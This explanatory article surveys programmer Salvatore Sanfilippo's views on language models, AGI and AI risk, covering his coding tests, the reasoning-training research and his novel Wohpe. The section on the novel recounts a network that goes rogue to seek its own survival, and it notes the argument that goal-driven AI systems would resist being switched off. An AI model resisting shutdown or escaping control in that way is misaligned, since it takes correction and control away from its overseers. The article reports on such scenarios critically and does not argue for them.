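# Salvatore Sanfilippo (antirez) on AGI, the limits of language models and AI risk

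## Who Sanfilippo is and the terms his arguments use

Salvatore Sanfilippo, known online as antirez, is an Italian programmer, born in Sicily in 1977, who created the database Redis. Since January 2024 he has often written about large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. On his personal blog, also called antirez, he reports where the models fail in his own programming, argues that LLMs may be enough to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), and warns that AI could cause human extinction. He is not an AI researcher, but he uses the models heavily and builds software that runs them.

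### From Redis to DwarfStar

Sanfilippo released Redis in 2009. It keeps its data in a computer's main memory, where programs can read and write it very fast. Many websites use it as a cache, a store of answers they will soon need again. He began it because his start-up's web log analyser, LLOOGG, had outgrown ordinary databases, and he led the project for eleven years while VMware, Pivotal and then Redis Labs paid him. Before Redis, he worked in computer security. He wrote the network tool hping and in 1998 published the idle scan, a way to probe a machine's ports without revealing the prober's address to that machine.

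He stepped down in June 2020. In *Don't fall into the anti-AI hype* (January 2026), antirez says he left to write a novel about AI, universal basic income and a society adapting to automated work. He didn't mention a novel in the 2020 farewell post on his blog, where he complained that Redis had turned him into a maintainer who spent his days checking other people's code, and said he had no plans. The two accounts are broadly compatible, since the book appeared in 2022 after two years of work, but the novel was probably not his only reason for leaving.

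Sanfilippo returned to Redis part-time in December 2024. *Welcome back to Redis, antirez* (Trollope and Sanfilippo, 2024) describes his role as an "evangelist", a go-between for the company and its users, on a normal salary plus stock options. In it, Sanfilippo says he wrote his first neural network library in 2003 and that Claude, Anthropic's model, had become his partner for reasoning, editing and code. He was soon writing code for Redis again. His new data type, the vector set, stores embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network learns so that similar things get similar lists. In his demonstration, a search for films close to *The Matrix* returned *Ex Machina* with a similarity of 0.868 and *Akira* with 0.864. At about the same time, he started a YouTube channel about AI, its use in programming and its social and economic effects.

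DwarfStar followed in May 2026. It is an inference engine, a program that loads a trained model's parameters (the numbers set by training) and computes with them to produce text. Sanfilippo wrote it to run open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on computers that a person can own. The obstacle is memory, because a model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. At 2 bits it takes up 25. DwarfStar stores some parts of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash at 2 bits and others at 8, so the model can run on a machine with 96 or 128 gigabytes of memory. In *A few words on DS4* (May 2026), he says he built the engine in a week of 14-hour days with the help of OpenAI's GPT 5.5. He also says he had never before used a local model for serious work he would normally give to Claude or GPT.

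By late November the project's documentation, Sanfilippo's *ds4* (2026), listed several more open-weight models, including versions of GLM and Qwen, and covered Apple, NVIDIA and AMD hardware. He still calls the software beta quality and says AI agents did much of the coding. He credits llama.cpp, an older engine written largely by hand, with making his own possible.

All this gives him a stake in the debate over open-weight models. DwarfStar is useful only while companies keep publishing strong ones, and antirez (2026), in *The real AI risk is inside the labs*, calls such models the mildest of the risks from AI. His view does seem to predate the software. In January 2026, months before DwarfStar, he already feared that a few companies would control AI and took comfort in the open models coming out of China. His Redis stock options also give him a stake in the broader question of how useful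 AI is, because the company hopes to sell to people who build AI applications.

### The novel *Wohpe*

When the Italian edition of the novel, *Wohpe*, came out in 2022, antirez told readers of his blog that an Italian science fiction book from a small or medium publisher does well if it sells 500 copies. The developer Loris Cro (2022) retells the opening in *The First English Review of Wohpe*. A neural network with 10¹⁶ parameters, carried in a self-driving car, goes rogue and behaves as if it wanted freedom and survival. The network outdrives the cars that chase it but understands too little of the world to reach its goal. A worldwide ban on strong AI (AI with a general intelligence like a person's) follows. Twenty years later, with the climate increasingly out of control, humanity suspends the ban to create Wohpe, a large neural network. According to the synopsis of Laurana Editore's *Wohpe*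 (2022), it may be "their salvation, or the end of everything".

In *Control the ideas, not the code* (July 2026), antirez says that he published the book before ChatGPT existed, and that it predicted many things that have since happened and others that he believes will happen. The Italian original did come out before ChatGPT, but the English edition came out two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In *Leggendo Wohpe*, Vicki Boykis recalls adjusting the English edition's sentences with him in the last weeks of that year. But Cro had already described the rogue car, the ban and the suspension in August, so the premise cannot have come from late edits to the English.

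It is harder to say what the book got right, because he gives no list there. The description of a 2025 podcast interview with him, Metacast's *Open-source, complexity & AI coding*, says the novel anticipated "a lot of what is happening today with AI" but gives no list either. The plot also isn't a forecast, because a novelist chooses events to make a story and attaches no probabilities to them, so a ban that never came doesn't count as a wrong prediction. *Wohpe* does show that Sanfilippo was thinking about very large networks and loss of control before most programmers had used a chatbot.

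Cro doubted the part of the story in which a network picks up an animal's instinct for self-preservation from driving data. He doubted it would do so even from a larger body of material produced by creatures that have the instinct, because he thinks much of our kind of intelligence comes from our genes, though he adds that he is no AI expert. Many AI safety researchers would reply that a system with almost any goal has a reason to resist being switched off, even without the instinct, because it would then fail at that goal.

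### What his authority rests on

Sanfilippo's best evidence comes from practice. He works on systems software, where a mistake tends to show up as a crash or a wrong result, and he uses the models on it every day. In January 2026, he had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write a C library that runs a small embedding model. The agent took five minutes and wrote 700 lines. The library gave the same output as PyTorch, the standard framework, but ran about 15% slower. For DwarfStar, he compared his engine with others and found that some of them contained more errors than his. One error was in the code for attention, the step in which a model weighs the earlier parts of a text against each other, and it made those engines do unnecessary work on long inputs. Finding that sort of bug takes detailed knowledge of what a model computes when it writes a word.

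He cannot tell from that knowledge why the computation works so well, or what a larger network will be able to do. When his end-of-2025 reflections on AI reached Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, several readers questioned his authority on the subject. One said that accomplishment in one field does not make a person worth listening to in another. Another said that his experience would have added weight if he had written only about how useful the tools are, but that many of his claims were about AI research, in which he had no qualifications. Others answered that a blog post is just a person writing down what he thinks.

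The complaint is fair, and it is a reason to give less weight to what he asserts about AGI or extinction without argument, but it doesn't weaken his arguments. It is also unclear how much better the specialists have done. In *AI is different* (August 2025), antirez says that deep models are poorly understood and that even the most prominent experts have repeatedly overestimated and underestimated them. If he is right, his own predictions deserve the same suspicion.

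Programmers give his opinions considerable weight. The developer Simon Willison linked to the January post on the day it appeared and was glad that "someone was brave enough to say this". But Willison (2026) was endorsing the claim that AI is useful to software developers, which is the one Sanfilippo is best qualified to make.

### Tokens, training and chains of thought

An LLM reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *How might LLMs store facts* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) uses the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", after which a good model gives "basketball" a high probability. To produce an answer, a chatbot's software repeatedly picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

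The model learns to do this in pre-training, the first and largest stage of its training. Pre-training is the "P" in GPT, which stands for "generative pre-trained transformer" (Sanderson and Sun, 2024, *Transformers, the tech behind LLMs*). A transformer is the kind of network that nearly all LLMs use. The text supplies the right answers, because at each position the training program can check what probability p the model gave to the token that actually comes next. The program then computes a penalty of −ln p. If the model gave "basketball" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1; if it gave 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. The program adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the average penalty, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. Real models have hundreds of billions of parameters, according to Sanderson and Sun, and the car in *Wohpe* has more than ten thousand times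 as many.

If the network completes the phrase correctly without being told that Jordan was a basketball player, that suggests its parameters hold some association between him and the sport. How much more they hold is disputed. Critics have called LLMs "stochastic parrots", meaning that they recombine text by probability without representing what it means. In *Reflections on AI at the end of 2025*, antirez takes this to mean that the model represents neither the meaning of the prompt nor what it is about to say, and he rejects both claims.

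Pre-training rewards a model for continuing text as the original writer did, whether or not the writer was right. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a later stage that rewards the model for passing an automatic check, such as a known answer to a sum or a set of tests for a program. The model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Sanfilippo's example is making a program run faster, where the check can be a measurement of its running time. The method rewards only what the check measures. A Hacker News reader wondered whether a model trained on speed alone would write code that is faster but harder for people to understand and extend.

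Chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. According to antirez, it helps for two reasons. First, it adds relevant facts and concepts to the text the model uses to produce its next token, which he likens to an internal search. Second, reinforcement learning trains the model to choose tokens that lead, step by step, towards a useful reply.

In *Reasoning models are just LLMs* (February 2025), antirez insists that a reasoning model is the same kind of machine as other LLMs. He points out that DeepSeek R1, an early open-weight reasoning model, still predicts one token at a time and has no separate module for symbolic logic. He is right about the architecture, but the training did change. Someone who said that next-token prediction on human text would never produce good reasoning could still say so without contradiction. So when antirez writes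 "LLM", he means the architecture, regardless of how the model was trained.

"Weights" is another word for parameters, hence the term "open-weight". A closed model, by contrast, runs on its owner's servers, and customers use it over the internet. Most of the strongest models are closed and belong to frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The owner of a closed model can monitor its use, change it or withdraw it, but nobody can withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

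### What he means by AGI

AGI usually means AI that matches human ability across most intellectual work. Sanfilippo uses the term freely but does not define it in his main posts. He comes closest in *AI is useless, but it is our best bet for the future* (March 2025), where, without using the term, he imagines a system "at the same level as the brightest humans" but no better. He says people could run millions of copies of it, and research that would have taken centuries might then take decades.

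This is a high bar because it compares AI with the best minds, not the average worker, and requires it to move human knowledge forward. In the same post, he says that if AI stayed near its level at the time and improved just enough to put many translators, programmers, drivers and actors out of work, the result would be a disappointment and perhaps not worth the upheaval. The change he imagines also depends largely on the number of copies, since one more brilliant scientist would make little difference. A few million of them working in parallel would change the pace of science even if none surpassed a human.

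His later posts do not keep to this standard. In August 2025 he wrote of AI becoming "significantly more useful and independent of humans" and replacing a sizable share of workers, which is a lower threshold and closer to one an economist would use. In December he said that LLMs might get us to AGI but did not explain the term. By July 2026 he was treating AGI as something that a country can have and might use to lock in military dominance. The difference matters most for the December claim, because a system that can do most office work and one that can match the best living mathematicians might arrive years apart, and he does not say which he expects LLMs to become.

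## The reasoning limits he found in his own programming

Between January 2024 and July 2026, Sanfilippo described on his blog several tests of LLMs on his own work. He first reported that they were limited in subtle reasoning of any kind, then in finding inventive solutions, and finally in the overall design of a program. The models in the early tests are long obsolete, so their failures are only of historical interest.

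### January 2024: a Bloom filter and a weight format

In January 2024, antirez wrote that LLMs could do no more than interpolate within their training data, meaning fill in between known points. A model that had seen programs for sorting names and reading spreadsheets could write one that sorts the names in a spreadsheet, but it could not invent a new method of sorting. He thought even this ability was inconsistent, and that models failed "disastrously" wherever a task needed subtle reasoning. Still, he said a model that could interpolate freely among all the code it had seen would replace 99% of programmers without inventing anything.

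Sanfilippo found language models useful for some programming tasks. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, wrote a script that grouped the bookings of his Airbnb apartments by month. The script worked on the first try, and he doubted that the model's training data included quite that script. He ran into the models' limits when he used them for systems programming in C.

His main example was a Bloom filter, a compact record of which items are in a set. The filter is an array of bits that all start at 0. To add an item, the program runs k hash functions on it, each of which turns the item into a position in the array, and sets those k bits to 1. To look an item up, it checks the same k bits. If any is 0, nobody added the item. If all are 1, somebody probably did, but other items may have set those bits by chance, which makes a false positive. For n items and a target false-positive rate p, the standard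 formulas for the number of bits m and the number of hash functions k are:

m = −n ln p / (ln 2)²  and  k = (m/n) ln 2

Sanfilippo asked for a filter that would hold 100,000 items with at most 5% false positives. The formulas give about 623,500 bits and 4 hash functions. GPT-4 wrote both formulas into its program but did not use the one for the number of hash functions. Its code set only two bits per item and included a comment telling the user to add more hash functions if needed.

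He gives no error rate for this code, but it can be calculated. After 100,000 insertions with two hash functions, the share of bits set to 1 is 1 − e^(−200,000/623,500), or about 0.274. A new item is a false positive if both its bits are already set. If the hashes are independent, the probability of this is 0.274², or about 7.5%, so the program missed the accuracy he had asked for. Four hash functions would have given 5.0%.

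His own complaint was about the hash functions. When he asked separately for a single function with many unrelated outputs, GPT-4 wrote one that mixed a number, `hash_id`, into the hash at every character. He thought this was much better, and concluded that the model could write such a function when asked but couldn't infer that the larger task needed one. Mixtral, a smaller open-weight model, added `hash_id` only once, at the end, which he called "extremely poor".

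GPT-4 did not really manage even the part of the task that Sanfilippo credited it with. Its function multiplies the running value by 33 at each step and adds the next character plus `hash_id`. For a string of L characters, `hash_id` therefore shifts the result by `hash_id` × (33^L − 1)/32, which is the same for every string of that length. Two strings of equal length that collide under one `hash_id` will tend to collide under the others too. Mixtral's function has much the same fault.

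The other failure concerned a file format. The inference engine llama.cpp can store each of a model's parameters in 6 bits, with the lower 4 bits in one array and the upper 2 in another. To read a parameter, a program joins the two pieces into a number from 0 to 63, subtracts 32 and multiplies the result by a scale that 16 parameters share. Sanfilippo gave GPT-4 the data structure's declaration and the short function that decodes it, and asked for a description of the format, but GPT-4 gave a muddled explanation. When he asked for a simpler decoding function instead, GPT-4 wrote code that used the wrong indexes and mishandled negative numbers. He worked out the format with pen and paper.

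He bet that models would manage this within "a matter of months", with a bit of scaling and no breakthrough. DwarfStar, which he built with GPT 5.5 in 2026, relies on similarly packed parameters, so models did manage it. It is unclear whether they took months or longer.

### May 2025: a corrupted graph in Redis

The next test came from Redis' vector sets, which store embeddings as nodes in a graph. Each node links to similar ones, and a search follows these links towards the best match. The links must be reciprocal, so if A links to B, B must also link to A. When Redis deletes B, it follows B's links to find the nodes that link back and removes those links. If corruption in a saved file has erased B's link to A, Redis deletes B without visiting A, which still has a link to the freed memory. Following that link can crash the server, and such bugs are a common security hole.

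Sanfilippo saved the graph's links because rebuilding the graph from the embeddings would take about 100 times longer. An earlier version of Redis' *hnsw.c* loaded the links by turning each saved node number back into a memory address, and it rejected numbers that matched no node. It did not check that each link had a matching link in the opposite direction.

On 29 May 2025, Sanfilippo described his attempt to add the check. The obvious method is to take each link from A to B and scan B's list for A. A node can have 32 links on the lowest level of the graph by default, according to his *hnsw.h*, so checking one node there can take about a thousand comparisons. The check worked, but loading 20 million vectors took about 90 seconds instead of 45.

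He asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's strongest models at the time, for something faster. It suggested sorting each list so that the program could use binary search, which would find an entry among 32 in five or six steps. He already knew that trick and doubted it would help with such short lists, but Gemini suggested nothing better.

His own first idea was a table with an entry for every link. The program would add the entry when it first met the link and delete it when it met the partner, so anything left over would be broken. Then he saw that he could drop the table and use XOR, an operation that compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. A number XORed with itself gives 0. If each link has a code that is the same in both directions, and the program XORs all the codes together, healthy pairs cancel. With codes of four bits:

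| Link codes in the file | XOR of all of them | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0101, 0011, 0101, 0011 | 0000 | Every link has its partner |
| 0101, 0011, 0101 | 0011 | The program detects a stray link |
| 0101, 0011, 0110 | 0000 | Three stray links cancel, and the program misses them |

He suspected that the last case could occur and asked Gemini, which confirmed the risk because memory addresses tend to be similar. He added that they are also easy to guess, so an attacker might forge links that cancel. His solution was to combine each link with a random secret seed, run the result through a hash function that returns 128 bits, and XOR those outputs. With a good hash function, the probability that stray links cancel by accident is about 1 in 2¹²⁸, and an attacker who does not know the seed cannot work out which links to forge. He put the idea into Redis. In version 8.0.4, his *mixer.h* mixes two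 secret numbers with a pair of node numbers, ordered so that both directions of a link give the same result.

The scheme he described on the blog still has a gap, which he does not mention. If a corrupted file lists B twice under A and never lists A under B, the two copies have identical codes and cancel out regardless of the seed. The gap may not matter much, since Redis leaves this protection off by default and he meant it only as a best effort.

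He concluded that AI was still "so incredibly behind human intelligence" and that unusual, imprecise solutions like this one were extremely hard for LLMs. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one conversation in which one strong model missed a good idea. A programmer is also more likely to write about outdoing a model than about getting the answer from it. He knew the code far better than Gemini did, and most human programmers would probably have missed the idea too. Chess programs have long XORed random numbers together to identify positions, so Gemini failed to apply a known trick in a new place, which is the sort of thing interpolation ought to allow. He also granted that he might have thought along these lines only because he had a "smart duck" to talk to, a reference to programmers who find bugs by explaining their code to a rubber duck.

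His update that July is better evidence because it rested on daily use. antirez called LLMs "good amplifiers and bad one-man-band workers". They caught bugs in his vector set code before any user ran into them, but when left alone with a nontrivial goal, they wrote fragile programs that were larger than necessary. He therefore advised against coding agents, which edit files and run commands by themselves, and moved code by hand between his terminal and the chat window.

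### January and February 2026: hours instead of weeks

Six months later, he had changed his mind. On 11 January 2026, antirez listed four tasks he had done "in hours instead of weeks", mostly by prompting Claude Code and checking its work. One was the embedding library that the agent wrote in five minutes. The agent also added support for international characters to linenoise, his library for editing a line of text in a terminal, and built a test system around an emulated terminal that reports what each character cell displays. It then fixed intermittent failures in the Redis tests. The failures depend on timing and are tedious to reproduce, so the agent ran the tests repeatedly and inspected the processes. Finally, he gave it the design document for changes he had already made to streams, another Redis data type, and it reproduced his work in about 20 minutes.

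The models of 2024 had nearly always failed him at systems programming, but he now found the field "particularly apt" for them. He thought they did best on projects that are isolated and easy to represent as text. Another likely reason for the improvement is that an agent can compile a program, see that it fails and try again, which GPT-4 could not do in his 2024 chats. Others noticed the change at the same time, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison quoted in February as saying that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

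The four tasks are good evidence that models had become much better at carrying out a design, but unlike the test of May 2025, they did not require the agent to find an idea that its user lacked. In each, the agent could check its work against something, such as a failing test, the output of PyTorch or a finished design. The streams work began with a document that already contained the ideas.

In February, Sanfilippo had Claude Code write an emulator for the Z80, a processor found in many home computers of the 1980s. The agent had only his specification, some documentation and test files, with no internet access and no guidance while it worked. After 20 or 30 minutes it had 1,200 lines of C that passed ZEXDOC and ZEXALL, two demanding tests of the processor's instructions. He watched it add one class of instructions after another and track down its own bugs, and argued that a program "uncompressing"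 code from its training data would not behave this way.

This only partly revises his interpolation claim. Programmers have published many Z80 emulators, and he says that models normally combine known techniques into new code, which is close to the blending he had credited them with in 2024. The blending now reached further and worked more reliably. He also pointed out that withholding the documentation would make a more compelling test, which he hadn't run. When he extended the project to the ZX Spectrum, a computer built around the Z80, the agent had trouble loading programs from a simulated cassette. It had chosen the wrong abstractions, and the loading worked only after he proposed a different structure for the code.

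### April 2026: can repetition replace intelligence?

In April, he turned to a harder kind of reasoning, finding security bugs. Anthropic had just restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it completed in 3 of 10 attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens, or about $12,500. Models kept making progress as the institute raised their budgets. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Breunig (2026) concluded from this that defenders must spend more tokens finding flaws than attackers spend exploiting them. Breunig compared this to proof of work, in which cryptocurrency miners compete by making huge numbers of guesses.

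antirez answered that the comparison fails. A miner who keeps guessing is certain to succeed eventually. A model that keeps reading the same code soon runs out of meaningfully different things to try, and from then on the limit is its intelligence, however many more runs it gets. His example was a bug in the operating system OpenBSD that, according to Anthropic, had gone unnoticed for 27 years before Mythos found it (it is now patched). It arises from several conditions that look harmless one by one and cause a crash only in combination. He tried an inferior model, naming OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120b as a cheap one to test. He said that such models flag suspicious-looking code without understanding how the parts combine, and that somewhat stronger models often report nothing, because they hallucinate less but still don't see the real bug.

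The disagreement is about whether a weak model's chance of finding the bug is very small or zero. If each run finds it with probability p, then at least one of M independent runs finds it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^M. If p is one in a thousand, a thousand runs succeed 63% of the time and three thousand succeed 95% of the time, but if p is zero, no number of runs is enough. Sanfilippo says p is zero for this bug, but he gives no number of runs, and a few failures would be expected in either case.

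Published tests had already raised doubts about it. Stanislav Fort's security company, AISLE, builds bug-finding systems that work with many models, so he has an interest in showing that the model matters less than the system around it. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight models the relevant piece of OpenBSD code. GPT-OSS-120b, the model Sanfilippo had named, explained the whole combination in a single attempt. Most of the others did not, and one called the code robust.

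However, Fort's models were told where to look, and *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* objects that they also received detailed hints about what to look for. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, another security company, gave models less help. It ran five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, eight times each. When they had to search the whole file, none fully explained the bug. When they saw only the faulty function, Opus 4.6 and the open-weight Qwen 3.6 Plus each did so in one of their eight runs. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 20 runs is about 93%. The failures on the whole file don't imply that the chance of success is zero, since a model that succeeds in one run out of ten will fail eight times in a row 43% of the time.

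Repeated runs also produce bug reports that somebody has to check, whereas anyone can instantly verify a miner's answer in proof of work. After a reader's challenge, Fort gave six models the repaired version of a different, simpler piece of faulty code, three times each. Three of the models still reported a vulnerability in all three runs. This supports Sanfilippo's point about hallucination, although GPT-OSS-120b, alone among the six, got every run right. AISLE's *System Over Model* later reported that small models could find that simpler bug while scanning a whole codebase, but did not report the same for the OpenBSD bug.

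Sanfilippo was probably right that intelligence matters more than budget for the subtlest bugs, but too confident that a weaker model will never find them. Breunig was writing mainly about spending more on the same strong model, which does help a lot. Mythos itself found the OpenBSD bug during a series of about a thousand runs.

### Controlling the ideas

By the spring, the limits he reported in his own work were about design. In May 2026, antirez described building a new array type for Redis with AI help. It took four months, about what he would have needed alone, but he got much more done. Partway through, he realised that the data structure he had picked could not handle very large index numbers without wasting memory, and replaced it. Then he read all the code line by line and found "many small inefficiencies or design errors" in a program that already worked. He concluded that high-quality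 systems programming still required a person to be fully involved. In June, he added that AI-written code fell short of the best hand-written software in structure and economy, though he felt that it usually beat decent hand-written code when well managed.

On 13 July, antirez wrote that LLMs are very good at "locally optimal code" and "worse (but improving) with big ideas". He advised programmers to control the ideas and mostly stop reading the code. They should specify the design, ask the model to explain how a part works, judge whether that is the right approach, and spend the time they save on testing. He still reviewed every line that went into Redis, out of respect for its users, but expected the newest models to catch more errors than he would.

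This seems to conflict with what he had written in May, when reading line by line had turned up real design errors. He believes better models explain the difference, and he may be right. But a programmer who only asks for explanations relies on them to match the code, and tests will not reveal a design that works but wastes memory. Nine days later, GPT 5.6 Sol added a new model to DwarfStar in about two hours without help, where earlier models had needed a lot of steering. antirez credited both the stronger model and the examples it found in his existing code, so many of the big ideas were already there to copy.

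Broader measurements from 2026 fit the split he describes between execution and design. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, rates models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human expert. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR researcher, the best model measured by January 2026 succeeded about half the time on software tasks of about five hours. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks could not give reliable figures above 16 hours. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, like most of what he gave Claude Code in January. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check.

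Research design is closer to what he means by big ideas. Researchers at Anthropic collected 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments and had experienced researchers choose the better one in each. They estimate that other researchers agree with those choices 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model they tested, agreed 60% of the time at its highest effort, and guessing would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about plus or minus ten points, so the model's score is barely distinguishable from guessing. Choosing between proposals also differs from designing software, and stronger models have come out since, so the result is weak evidence about AI at the end of 2026. Sanfilippo has not updated his own verdict on his blog either; at the start of December, its newest post was from 28 July.

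## Whether language models can reach AGI, and how soon

Sanfilippo thinks LLMs might reach AGI without a fundamentally new design. In December 2025, he called this "not impossible" and added that many radically different architectures could probably get there too. The claim is cautious enough that someone who puts the chance at 5% could agree with it. His argument for it is bolder, and experiments provide evidence about several of its steps.

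### From next-token prediction to reasoning

Antirez's argument starts with what models learn in pre-training. In January 2024 he thought LLMs could only interpolate, but he already held that predicting the next token forces a network to form some abstract model, though a "weak, patchy, and imperfect" one. By February 2025, he believed that pre-training gives a model the representations it needs for reasoning, and that later training mostly teaches it to use them. In his view, the model uses them through chain of thought, an internal search that reinforcement learning steers towards a useful answer.

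Pre-training uses human text, which is limited, but verifiable rewards let a model keep learning from its own attempts. Sanfilippo therefore thinks the supply of text no longer limits how far LLMs can scale.

Sanfilippo sums up an LLM as a "differentiable machine trained on a space able to approximate discrete reasoning steps". A network is differentiable if small changes to its parameters change its output smoothly, so the training program can calculate which way to adjust each one. Reasoning steps are discrete, since a rule of algebra either applies to an equation or it doesn't. Some researchers conclude from this that AI needs explicit symbols and rules. Sanfilippo doesn't spell out his answer to them, but he seems to mean that a smooth network can learn to approximate discrete steps closely enough. The model computes smooth probabilities, but the software then picks one token, which commits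 the model to a definite step such as "x = 4" that the next step builds on.

### The evidence from R1-Zero and s1

In February 2025, he relied on two papers that had just come out. In the first, DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes how it trained a model called R1-Zero. It started from a model with 671 billion parameters that had gone through pre-training only, and gave it no worked examples of reasoning. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and a program checked them. The training program then compared each answer's reward r with the rewards for the other answers to the same question:

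A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

If 4 of the 16 answers are right (r = 1) and the rest are wrong (r = 0), each right answer gets an A of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and the others less likely.

R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports a score of 71.0%, which was the published figure when Sanfilippo wrote. The model's answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had shown it how.

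He said that R1-Zero reasoned about as well as R1, the finished model, which had also learned from example solutions. That is true of AIME, where R1 scored 79.8%, but not of programming contests. On the contest site Codeforces, R1-Zero did better than about 80% of human competitors and R1 did better than 96%. R1-Zero's later training included no example solutions, but its pre-training text contained a lot of mathematics and code with the reasoning written out, and some web pages with answers from OpenAI's models.

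The second paper used no reinforcement learning. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions, had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning on each, and selected 1,000 that were difficult, varied and of good quality. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to imitate these solutions, which took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. The model had solved 8 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems before this training and solved 15 after it. It solved two more when the software stopped it from ending its reasoning and added the word "Wait". In one example, the model first counted two r's in "raspberry", then recounted after "Wait" and found three.

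Only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions used for training were correct, and training on all 59,000 examples gave a score of 53.3%, hardly better than training on 1,000. If the model had been learning mathematics from the examples, the errors should have hurt it and the extra examples should have helped. Muennighoff and colleagues hypothesize that the model could already reason and that the examples only activated this ability. Their experiment cannot show that the ability came from pre-training alone, because the Qwen model had already received further training before they began.

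### Does reinforcement learning add anything?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. Its measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is right. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original "base" models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128 than its trained version.

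An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. Reinforcement learning raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero, because successes on B were too rare to reinforce. The average score on one attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only A.

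Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. On one test, Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning for the 25 hardest problems it had solved and found at least one correct chain of thought for 24 of them.

This finding supports Sanfilippo's view of pre-training but weakens his point about scaling. If the base model could already produce the solutions, it probably learned to do so through next-token prediction, as he says. But if reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, it can't make up for a shortage of text. A lab would need a better base model to solve problems the current one can't. Yue and colleagues did find that a model can learn to solve such problems by training on a stronger model's solutions, but that depends on someone having built the stronger model.

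Several papers have disputed or qualified the result. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an answer only if the reasoning behind it is also right, and argues that reinforcement learning does promote correct reasoning. Outsiders rarely know what a base model was trained on, so Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems that take 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Reinforcement learning on problems of that length improved accuracy on the first attempt but not pass@128. When they used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could sometimes solve, pass@128 rose even on problems with 15 to 20, which the base model had almost never solved.

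Much harder problems are useless for training because if all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so A is zero and the model learns nothing. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, avoided this by giving models a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near or just beyond their limit before each round of reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points on average, and their method raised it by 9.8. The new ideas came from the teacher, though, so the models didn't improve on their own.

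Reinforcement learning also seems to depend on what a model has already learned. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had seen two-part problems learned to solve problems with three to five parts, while models that had seen only the separate parts did not improve. In *OMEGA* (2025), accuracy mostly stayed near zero on unfamiliar problems that called for a new strategy.

These results suggest that reinforcement learning can extend a skill well beyond the examples in pre-training, but only if the model already succeeds some of the time. That may be enough for Sanfilippo, since each extension brings harder problems within reach. It is less clear how long this can continue. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), longer training caused a sudden drop on programming problems, and the researchers had to reset part of the process to continue. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves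 that a standard algorithm can stall for an exponentially long time even when it starts from a good base model. Most of the experiments used models far smaller than those of the frontier labs, so they are better evidence of how reinforcement learning extends a skill than of how far it can.

### LeCun's case for world models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks LLMs are the wrong route. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he argued that an intelligent agent needs a world model, a network that predicts an action's results in abstract terms, so that the agent can compare plans before it acts. He considers text a poor source for learning such a model because people rarely write down what they know about the physical world. He left Meta in late 2025 to build a company around the idea, so he is probably among the scientists Sanfilippo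 meant when he mentioned new companies looking for alternatives to transformers.

LeCun has also argued that errors build up. If each token has a chance e of sending an answer permanently off course, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens stays on course 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens almost never does. Later results have weakened this argument, which assumes that a model cannot recover from a mistake. R1-Zero learned to go back and correct itself, and it got better as its answers got longer.

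The case for world models is harder to dismiss. Text contains nearly everything relevant to a mathematics contest, so a language model's success in one is weak evidence that it could control a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen. But AGI is about intellectual work, much of which needs no body, so LeCun could be right about robots and Sanfilippo right about AGI.

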